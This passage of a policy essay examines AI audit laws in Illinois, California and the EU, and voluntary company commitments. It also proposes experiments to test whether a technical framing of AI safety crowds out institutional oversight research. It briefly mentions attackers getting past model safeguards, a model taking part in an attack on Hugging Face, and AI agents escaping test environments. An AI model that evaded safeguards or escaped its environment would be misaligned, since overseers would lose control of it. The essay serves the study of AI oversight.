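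SB 813 also shows how the meaning of "AI safety" can affect who gets a say. The agency must convene working groups to help identify standards, and these must include engineers from competing AI companies and "AI safety experts", a term the law doesn't define. The agency need only consult consumer, labour and civil society organisations "as appropriate". If officials take "AI safety experts" to mean ML researchers, people who know how inspection works in other industries could have no guaranteed place in the discussion. Harding and Kirk-Giannini worry about this loss of standing, though it hasn't happened yet and the agency is free to prevent it.

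The other law, AB 1405, covers audits of "internal controls, processes, or systems" that companies need to comply with state law. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who sells or conducts such an audit from January 2029 must be on a public register. Auditors may not evaluate their own work or assign anyone who held a relevant job at the company in the past 12 months. Their reports must describe any material gaps in the evidence or access they had, so if a company withholds something, the report is likely to mention it. Auditors also suggest technical, operational or governance measures for each deficiency where appropriate. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register.

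Under AB 1405, licensed accountants meet the bill's independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards. The bill's drafters evidently expected some AI auditors to be accountants. Few accountants know how to red-team a model, so this is a strong sign that the drafters thought checking on AI developers requires skills other than machine learning.

The bill's rules on auditor independence became weaker in one respect as it progressed. Earlier versions banned auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bans them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit, so they could apply as soon as that work ends.

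### The European Commission and its code

The European Union gives a public authority more power. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model's source code or to the model through an interface. If necessary, it can tell a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

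A developer that fails an audit in Illinois might have to publish an embarrassing report and pay a fine, while in Europe it could lose the right to sell its model. This is the strongest institutional power among these measures, but the Commission's examination is more narrowly technical than the Illinois audit because the Act's evaluation power is about the model. The Commission can ask for documents about how the company works, but it has no equivalent of the annual report on whether senior staff have enough authority.

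Developers can use the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code was still a draft when Dobbe objected to its separate technical and non-technical working groups. He also pointed out that Bengio chaired both the working group on technical mitigation and the International AI Safety Report. This was not improper, but it meant that the same view of safety could influence both the evidence in the report and the rules in the code.

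The finished code, published in July 2025, partly addresses Dobbe's criticism. Its chapter on safety and security covers model evaluations and safeguards, but also who is responsible for risks inside a company, whether the company's culture encourages staff to raise concerns, and how it reports serious incidents. The division between working groups didn't keep these institutional measures out. It is harder to tell whether anyone looked for hazards that arise between technical and institutional measures, which was Dobbe's deeper worry. Under the code, the main job of independent outsiders is still to evaluate models.

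Dobbe expected a similar problem with the AI Act's product safety standards. He argued that such standards can never be enough because they concentrate on technical measures, and he cited a campaign group's finding that the bodies writing Europe's AI standards are heavily skewed towards the technology industry. If he is right, a company may prefer technical standards because a single certificate for a general-purpose model would cost much less than showing that each use of it is safe.

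### What companies have offered

The voluntary measures lean further towards testing. In *Advanced AI Framework*, a policy proposal from June 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed the obligations it thinks governments should place on developers. They include testing the most capable models for catastrophic risks, engaging external evaluators, disclosing results and incidents, and being accountable to the government. Most of these are forms of external oversight, which Anthropic, a leading developer, presents as a way to prevent catastrophes, although the outsiders it names are evaluators.

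In September 2026 Anthropic went further and committed to embedding third-party evaluators in the company, and OpenAI promised to match it. This could turn out to be technical or non-technical oversight. The evaluators might only test models, or they might also notice that managers had ignored a warning or shortened a test to meet a deadline, which no outside test of the finished model would reveal. That depends on which meetings they can attend and whom they may tell. Since the commitment is voluntary, the company could presumably end the arrangement if it disliked what they found.

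The Associated Press reported that the White House accord six technology companies signed the same month provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. None of these is an ML method, and only the auditor comes from outside the company. The accord is also voluntary, so it is unclear what would happen to a company whose auditor found that its controls didn't work.

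OpenAI has also proposed requiring developers to produce a safety case before a frontier training run. If a regulator had to approve the safety case, as often happens in aviation and medicine, the requirement would be close to licensing. If the developer only had to write the safety case and keep it, the requirement would add useful internal discipline but no external oversight.

| Measure | Who examines | What they mainly examine | After a bad finding |
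|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Auditor whom the developer hires | Organisation | Published report; a fine if the developer broke its own framework |
| California SB 813 | Approved verifier, if the developer wants one | Model or system | No direct penalty; the audit may matter in court |
| California AB 1405 | Registered auditor, including accountants | Organisation | Auditor recommends remedies |
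| New York RAISE Act | No required auditor | Company's disclosures | Attorney general can sue over violations |
| EU AI Act | European Commission or its experts | Model and documents | Fines, restriction or recall |
| Embedded evaluators | Third party inside the developer | Probably models, possibly decisions | Up to the developer |
| White House accord | Outside auditor | Internal controls | No legal penalty |

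### What auditors need to see

A technical tester can find faults that a reader of documents would miss. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that its model will refuse to help make biological weapons. An accountant can confirm that a filter exists, that somebody approved it and that staff update it every month, but not whether it works. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *Second Key Update*, a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, describe tests in which sophisticated attackers got past models' safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts.

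How much an auditor finds depends on her access to the model. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues distinguish black-box from white-box access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a model and look at the outputs. With white-box access, she can also examine its weights and internal calculations. She can then calculate, rather than guess, which changes to a question would push the model towards a harmful answer. She can also train the model a little further to see whether its refusals hide a dangerous ability. If she finds nothing with black-box access, the model may be safe or she may not have asked the right question, and white-box access makes the second explanation less likely.

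Casper and colleagues call the third kind outside-the-box access, which means information about how the company built and deployed the model, such as its training data, documentation and internal test results. This information is useful for the technical audit, because an auditor who knows what worried the company's testers can look there first. It also means that a technical audit can come close to an inspection of the organisation. If internal tests found a problem in March and the company released the model in April without fixing it, the auditor has learned something about the company's managers as well as its model.

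Technical tools can also make companies more willing to grant access. A developer has good reasons not to give its weights to every auditor who asks, and secure facilities like those the Singapore Consensus recommends would let outsiders test a model without being able to copy it. But a company with such a facility can still refuse access unless a law requires it. The Illinois law requires a company to open its files, and the Commission can demand access to a model.

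Outside testing creates its own risks, which makes it harder to decide who should set the terms. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that some recent incidents took place in the environments of outside partners, who often need models with weaker safeguards than the public gets. The company therefore asked every organisation that tests such models to commit to a set of best practices. This is a reasonable precaution, but it means that a developer is writing rules for the people who are supposed to check on it. A developer that wanted to get rid of an awkward tester could use similar rules as an excuse. A public body could set the security rules instead, although it would need technical staff to write them.

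### Who pays the auditor

An auditor can have better access and still depend on the company it audits. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that when METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, it used about $400,000 worth of computing on OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. The model that helped with the analysis came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. METR had practical reasons for this, since few nonprofits could easily spend $400,000 on one investigation and only a very capable model could help people read so many records. There is no sign that METR softened its findings. But oversight that relies on free computing from the company under investigation will run into trouble the first time a company refuses, and a model might be poor at detecting faults it shares with related models.

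Illinois and California both let the developer choose and pay its auditor. Both states forbid payment that depends on the result, and Illinois also forbids either party to have a financial interest in the other. These rules stop crude bribery, but an auditor who wants to be rehired next year still has a reason not to upset the client.

There is experimental evidence that auditors' independence matters, though it comes from pollution and not from AI. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied environmental audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the existing system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For some of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others check some of their measurements. Those auditors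 reported much more truthfully without better instruments, and the factories they audited then reduced their pollution.

Auditing an AI system is much harder than measuring chimney emissions, and there may be too few qualified auditors to assign them at random. Still, Illinois could try part of this fairly easily. Its law already charges large developers for the cost of administering the Act, and the state could collect auditors' fees the same way and choose the auditors itself.

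In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues drew on audits in finance, health and environmental regulation and concluded that audits alone were unlikely to make developers accountable. They thought the results would depend on institutional design, such as who accredits auditors, how auditors get access and what happens after they report. Under the new laws, California will have a register of auditors and Illinois requires that auditors get access, but neither state makes a company correct what its auditor finds.

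### Acceptance, or model testing by other people

These measures can be read as a sign that outside oversight has become an accepted part of AI safety. The Illinois law supports this reading well, since legislators put an audit of a company's internal controls into a safety law. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, a local news report, mentions that late amendments on auditors' qualifications and the content of audits addressed concerns from the developer Anthropic and the safety group Secure AI, among others. Their involvement suggests that they saw audits as relevant to their own work.

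On the other reading, the measures let outsiders in mainly to run tests, and so carry the technical framing into oversight. SB 813, the European code and Anthropic's proposal all fit this reading fairly well. So does Bengio and colleagues' description of recent rules and company frameworks, in which institutions are beginning to turn existing technical approaches into formal guidelines. Even the Illinois law, which requires a report on managers, names only one specific kind of expertise that an auditor must have experience hiring, technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. It has no similar requirement for expertise in how organisations fail.

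The second reading seems right about SB 813 and most of what companies have offered, but wrong about Illinois and AB 1405. It also overstates how much one concedes to the technical framing by accepting technical testing. An evaluator with full access to a model and the right to publish, whom the developer can't dismiss, would be a real check on that developer even if she never read the board's minutes. An auditor of internal controls who depends on the developer for next year's contract might be a much weaker check. For making developers answer to outsiders, the auditor's independence probably matters at least as much as whether she examines the model or the management.

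These laws are also better evidence of what legislators consider safety work than of what researchers do. A state can declare audits to be safety work without changing what an AI safety conference accepts. But the laws do create auditing jobs. MultiState observes that the "AI safety community" has until 2028 to build the expertise Illinois will need, which assumes that auditing is that community's responsibility. If the community sends only ML evaluators, they may treat the required assessment of internal controls as a brief addition to their test results, while accounting firms left to do the work may review procedures carefully without ever testing the models.

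## How the claim could be tested

A narrow definition of AI safety may have kept lawyers out of the field, or ML researchers already in it may have written a definition that suited their skills. Either would produce much the same agendas, papers and staff lists, so collecting more of these can't show which happened. Testing whether the technical framing narrows research requires changing the definition while the people stay the same, or finding a case where this has happened.

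Even with a very large dataset, researchers may learn little about causes, as research on grant applications shows. In *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016) analysed all 18,476 proposals submitted to an Australian government programme over five years. Applicants chose from 1,238 field-of-research codes and stated how much of the project belonged to each. Bromham and colleagues adapted a measure of biodiversity to score every proposal from 0 (a single field) to 1 (an even mix of very different fields). Their fitted equation gives a proposal scoring 0 a 20.5% chance of funding and one scoring 1 a 14.7% chance. The disadvantage remained when they allowed for the main field, the type of institution and the number of collaborators.

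A proposal that combined law and machine learning to study incident reporting might face the same disadvantage. Bromham and colleagues leave the cause of that disadvantage open. Reviewers may be unable to judge every part of a mixed proposal, or mixed proposals may be less focused and somewhat worse. The pattern seems to reverse over a whole career. *Interdisciplinary researchers attain better performance in funding* (2021) compared matched pairs of researchers and found that the interdisciplinary ones won more and larger grants in the long run. Both results could be right, because the 2021 study covers only people with a record of winning grants, and those who win them with mixed projects may be unusually good.

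*Editorial and peer review dynamics at elite general science journals*, a study of *Science* and *Science Advances*, calls experiments that hide authors' identities an ideal standard for identifying bias. The bias alleged here is against a kind of work, so hiding names would not help much, and experimenters would have to vary the work itself.

### Varying a proposal at random

In a vignette experiment, participants judge short invented cases whose details vary at random. Reviewers, funders and researchers could each read a one-page proposal about AI agents that escape from test environments. The proposal would vary in whether the work takes place inside or outside the developer, and in whether it uses ML methods or institutional measures. This gives four versions, one for each cell of the grid:

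- The developer's staff train a model to detect escapes.
- An independent laboratory tests how many escapes that model misses.
- The developer designs a procedure for reporting escapes to senior managers.
- Legal scholars work out what powers an inspector needs to find unreported escapes.

Participants would say whether the project is AI safety research and whether they would fund it from a limited AI safety budget. They would also estimate how much harm it could prevent and say whether someone else should pay for it. These questions are better than asking people to define AI safety because, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue, researchers may endorse a broad definition but apply a narrow one.

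All four versions should concern the same harm. When Bo and colleagues asked researchers to compare methods, the preference for research with human subjects shrank by 0.38 points if the risk was low and by 0.33 if it was in the future. Each effect was slightly larger than the 0.32-point gap between technical and sociotechnical researchers. If the proposal about inspectors concerned a milder or more distant harm than the others, experimenters could easily mistake an opinion about the harm for an opinion about inspectors.

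Suppose that 70% of participants would call an ML proposal safety research and 55% would say the same of an institutional one. Experimenters usually accept a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists, and want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of people who need to read each kind of proposal is then

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ (0.70 − 0.55)² ≈ 160.

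In the formula, 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for a 5% significance level and 80% power, and the middle bracket measures how much the answers would vary by chance. The experiment needs about 320 people, half reading an ML proposal and half an institutional one. Half of each group would read about outsiders, so the same sample can also show whether readers treat inside and outside work differently.

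The critics' complaint is mainly about work that is both external and institutional. People might accept outside testers and internal procedures but object to outside inspectors. To detect this, experimenters would have to compare the gap between inside and outside work when the methods are ML with the same gap when the methods are institutional. Detecting a 15-point difference between the two gaps would take nearly 1,300 people, four times the 320 needed to detect a single gap of that size. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's headcount, only an estimated 1,100 people work full-time in AI safety, so even 320 would be more than a quarter of them.

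Experimenters could recruit ML reviewers who don't specialise in safety, or ask each person to judge several proposals. The second option is cheaper, but participants who see several versions may guess what the experiment is about. One person's answers also tend to resemble each other, so the analysis couldn't treat them as independent.

Two recent surveys that included AI safety researchers were much smaller, with 93 participants (Bo and colleagues) and 111 (*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 2025). *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2019) is a closer model, because it showed researchers various technologies in random order to find out what they count as AI. Its first survey attracted 195 people, of whom 103 finished and 98 qualified as AI researchers. If 93 people each judged one proposal, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70%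 to about 42%, but would probably miss a much smaller fall.

The experiment would give better evidence about causes if it also varied the definition of AI safety. Half of the participants, chosen at random, could read a funding call that defines it as technical work on models, and the other half could read one that includes any work to reduce harm from AI. The two halves should then contain similar mixtures of engineers and lawyers, so if readers of the broad call were more willing to fund the inspection project, the definition would be the reason. One technical researcher whom Bo and colleagues interviewed suggested that studies of how people use computers might appeal more to AI safety researchers if their wording and stated motivation changed. Experimenters could test that suggestion in the same way.

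The main threat to this design is that survey respondents give up nothing by approving of inspectors, while a funder with real money to spend might still choose the familiar ML project. A real grant competition would avoid this problem, and researchers have already experimented with one in another field. In *Looking across and looking beyond the knowledge frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned evaluators to proposals at a leading research university. They argue that scores depend systematically on the "intellectual distance" between a proposal and the evaluator's expertise.

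An AI safety funder could send each proposal on oversight to randomly chosen ML researchers and legal scholars. If only the ML researchers rated a proposal poorly, they might not consider it safety research, or they might not know how to judge it, so the funder should ask for their reasons. Ignorance is a serious possibility. In *Not real or too soft?* (2025), a survey about publishing interdisciplinary research in software engineering, 14 participants gave examples of reviewers who lacked the necessary expertise, including one who apparently did not know what a factorial experiment was.

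The results would favour narrowing if participants expected the inspection project to prevent as much harm as the ML project but refused to fund it because it wasn't safety research, and if the broad definition made them more willing to fund it. The results would favour a division of labour if participants called the project governance and either funded it anyway or named a suitable funder. Experimenters should ask any funder named whether it supports such projects, because participants may wrongly assume that it does.

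Nobody appears to have run this experiment for AI safety. Bo and colleagues came closest, but they asked about research with human subjects and did not randomly vary a proposal. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) asked experts whether they agreed with up to 50 statements about what AI laboratories should do, including some about external scrutiny. But a researcher could strongly agree that laboratories should accept scrutiny and still think that studying it belongs to another field.

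### When a venue or funder changes its scope

Because the alleged narrowing takes years and experiments last minutes, researchers could instead compare an organisation that changed its stated scope with a similar one that didn't, over several years. If papers on oversight rose from 1% to 3% of the first organisation's papers and from 1% to 2% of the second's, the change of scope would have added about one percentage point. This assumes that the two would otherwise have followed the same trend.

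Conferences offer some real cases. Two large machine-learning conferences introduced tracks for position papers, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2024 and NeurIPS in 2025. These tracks accept arguments without new experiments, so a paper on whether developers should report near misses could fit. A third conference, ICLR, could serve as the control for years in which it had no such track. Roytburg and Miller have collected 7,979 papers from ICML and 10,599 from ICLR, but their collection leaves out ICML's 2025 papers, so it covers only one year of the new track.

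Oversight papers may also be too rare for this comparison. Strauss and colleagues found that about one in 230 papers from leading companies and universities mentioned audits or related documentation. If the rate at ICML were similar, researchers would need about 5,400 papers from before the change and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. They would need even more to subtract the trend at ICLR. A position-paper track also changes what form a paper can take without changing how safety is defined.

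The British government's renaming of its AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute in February 2025 would be a weak test of the claim. The new name mostly reflected a change in which harms the institute would concentrate on, and work on models was central under both names. The American institute also dropped "safety" from its name that year, so it can't serve as a control. If British research on inspection later declined, the new name would be only one of several possible reasons.

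A funder that widened its grant call would be a better case, because it would have records of who applied and who was turned down. One of Bo and colleagues' interviewees, who helps review grants, has noticed promising movement towards funding sociotechnical research. If several funders widen their calls in different years, those that haven't yet done so can serve as controls. The main threat is that a funder may widen its call because it has started receiving good proposals on oversight, in which case the proposals would have caused the new definition.

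Myers (2019) dealt with a similar problem in *Scientist led or mission oriented*. He studied competitions in which the US National Institutes of Health set aside $2–3 million for research on a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. Some proposals of equal quality had different chances of winning because of unrelated limits on the institutes' budgets. Comparing these proposals let Myers separate the effect of the money from the merits of the applicants. The winners published more than the losers, and their work moved closer to the aims of the competition, but both effects faded after four to five years.

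Myers also estimates that a scientist would need to expect about $4 million to change the direction of her research by 30%, a common change in his data. The sum probably doesn't carry over to AI safety, since biomedical laboratories are expensive and a legal scholar mostly needs a salary. But it suggests that ML researchers might keep working on models even if everyone agreed that inspection was safety research. Anyone who studies a widened call should therefore check whether it attracts new people as well as changing what existing grant-holders do, and should follow them for more than five years. The abstract of *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) also reports that more productive scientists pursue the targeted grants, which may more than offset the high cost of getting scientists to change direction.

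Some evidence from journals suggests that a venue's stated scope matters. *Evaluating interdisciplinary research* (Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy, 2025) examined 128,950 manuscripts submitted to 62 journals, including rejected ones, and measured how widely each manuscript's topic and references ranged across disciplines. A one-standard-deviation increase in topic range went with a 1.2-percentage-point lower chance of acceptance, while the same increase in reference range went with a 0.9-percentage-point higher chance. Manuscripts with wide-ranging topics did no worse if their references also ranged widely. At journals that the publisher classed as interdisciplinary, there was no penalty of either kind.

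This could be because editors and reviewers become more welcoming when their journal claims a wide scope, or because authors send different manuscripts to such journals. Xiang and colleagues say that more research is needed to establish causes. The effects are small either way. If reviewers treated oversight papers the way these journals treated mixed topics, peer review would explain only a little of the shortage.

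If a funder widened an AI safety call to include non-technical oversight, a lasting rise in strong proposals from people who had failed to find funding elsewhere would support the claim that the technical framing excludes such work. If those people had previously won governance grants for the same work, the wider call would have changed only its label, which fits a division of labour. No published study appears to have made this comparison for AI safety yet.

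### Sorting papers by rules agreed in advance

Before-and-after comparisons depend on a reliable count of oversight research. The choice of categories partly determined the results of existing counts, for example by placing governance under ethics. Opinion surveys have a similar problem. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that support for prioritising AI safety had grown among ML researchers since 2016, when 47% wanted it to have higher priority, but warns that the two surveys may have defined AI safety differently.

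Critics and defenders of the technical framing could write the coding rules together and publish them before anyone sorted a paper. Coders would then read agendas and papers with the authors' names, venue and date removed, and record who does the proposed work, what methods it uses and which harm it concerns. They would record separately whether the authors call it safety research, so that the label would not affect how they classified the work.

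At least two people should sort the same papers, and their agreement should be public. Roytburg and Miller did this for 120 of their decisions about which papers to keep. They report a Cohen's kappa of 0.925, a measure that corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

But they also mention 111 examples, apparently the number on which the annotators agreed, and 111 out of 120 is exactly 92.5%, so the figure is probably the uncorrected rate of agreement. If each annotator kept half of the papers, they would agree on 50% by chance, and kappa would be 0.85. If each kept 80%, kappa would be about 0.77. Even 0.77 is respectable, but it doesn't show whether the rules were good, because two people who follow a rule that algorithmic audits are ethics will agree about every audit.

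Overall agreement is also a poor guide for rare subjects. If one paper in 230 is about oversight, a coder who misses every such paper will still be right about more than 99% of papers. Researchers should report agreement on the oversight papers separately.

Rejected papers could be especially informative, and ICLR publishes their reviews along with those of accepted papers. Researchers could compare reviews of oversight papers with reviews of similarly rated ML papers, and count how often reviewers object to the subject and how often to the quality of the work. The critics would have more support if reviewers praised oversight papers but rejected them as off topic, particularly if those papers were never published elsewhere. If the papers soon came out in law or governance journals and technical safety researchers cited them there, that would support the critics' opponents.

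The greatest weakness of this design is that authors who expect rejection don't submit. A conference might have rejected no papers on inspection only because lawyers expected it to and submitted none. Coders could also recognise a well-known paper without its title page, though this matters less if the coding rules leave little to their judgment.

Researchers have tried parts of this design. Roytburg and Miller checked agreement between annotators, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted papers by proposed remedy. Neither pair's categories were neutral about where oversight belongs. A count with neutral categories would need no new data.

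### Comparing research with what investigators recommend

Judging whether there are too few oversight papers requires an estimate of the need for them as well as an accurate count. One way to estimate the need is to collect the remedies that investigators recommend after AI incidents, sort them into the four cells of the grid, and compare each cell's share of the remedies with its share of the research. If outside inspection made up a quarter of the remedies but only one in 200 papers, that would be a reason to suspect that it gets too little research.

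People make a similar comparison in medicine. Coburn, in *Why researchers change direction*, notes that some diseases receive more research funding than others relative to the harm they do worldwide. Epidemiologists can express that harm in deaths or years of illness. AI has no comparable measure, and counting incidents would give a fatal crash the same weight as a chatbot's bad advice. A disease may also receive little money because nobody has a promising idea for treating it, and the same may be true of some remedies for AI incidents.

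Many remedies need no research, such as Uber's decision to put a second person back in each test car after the crash in Tempe. So it would be better to count the questions that investigators needed to answer and couldn't. For instance, the NTSB found that no comprehensive study had examined whether states' rules made the testing of self-driving cars safer. Sociologists call such gaps "undone science", meaning research that people outside a field have asked for and nobody has carried out.

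Researchers could list all the unanswered questions in a set of incident reports, classify them as technical or institutional, and check five years later which ones had been studied. They would have to look for studies in law, transport and public administration as well as computer science. If scholars in those fields had answered the institutional questions about as quickly as ML researchers answered the technical ones, the division of labour would be working. If the institutional questions were still open, and were no harder or more expensive to study, the charge of under-investment would look much stronger.

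The main threat to this test comes from the investigators' instructions. A team allowed to examine only how a model behaved will raise mostly technical questions, as the outside investigators at OpenAI did. Comparisons should therefore use reports by investigators who were free to examine the model, the company and its regulators. Few such reports exist for AI so far. Incident reports also provide little evidence about catastrophes that haven't happened yet, which are the main concern of many safety researchers.

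Nobody appears to have made this comparison for AI safety. Raji and Dobbe, and separately Kroll and colleagues, examined the causes of accidents but did not match them with the research that followed. Even a large gap would not show that the technical framing caused it, since researchers may have avoided institutional questions because companies withheld the records. Researchers could begin to separate the two explanations by checking whether these questions also go unanswered when the records are public, as they largely are for the Tempe crash.
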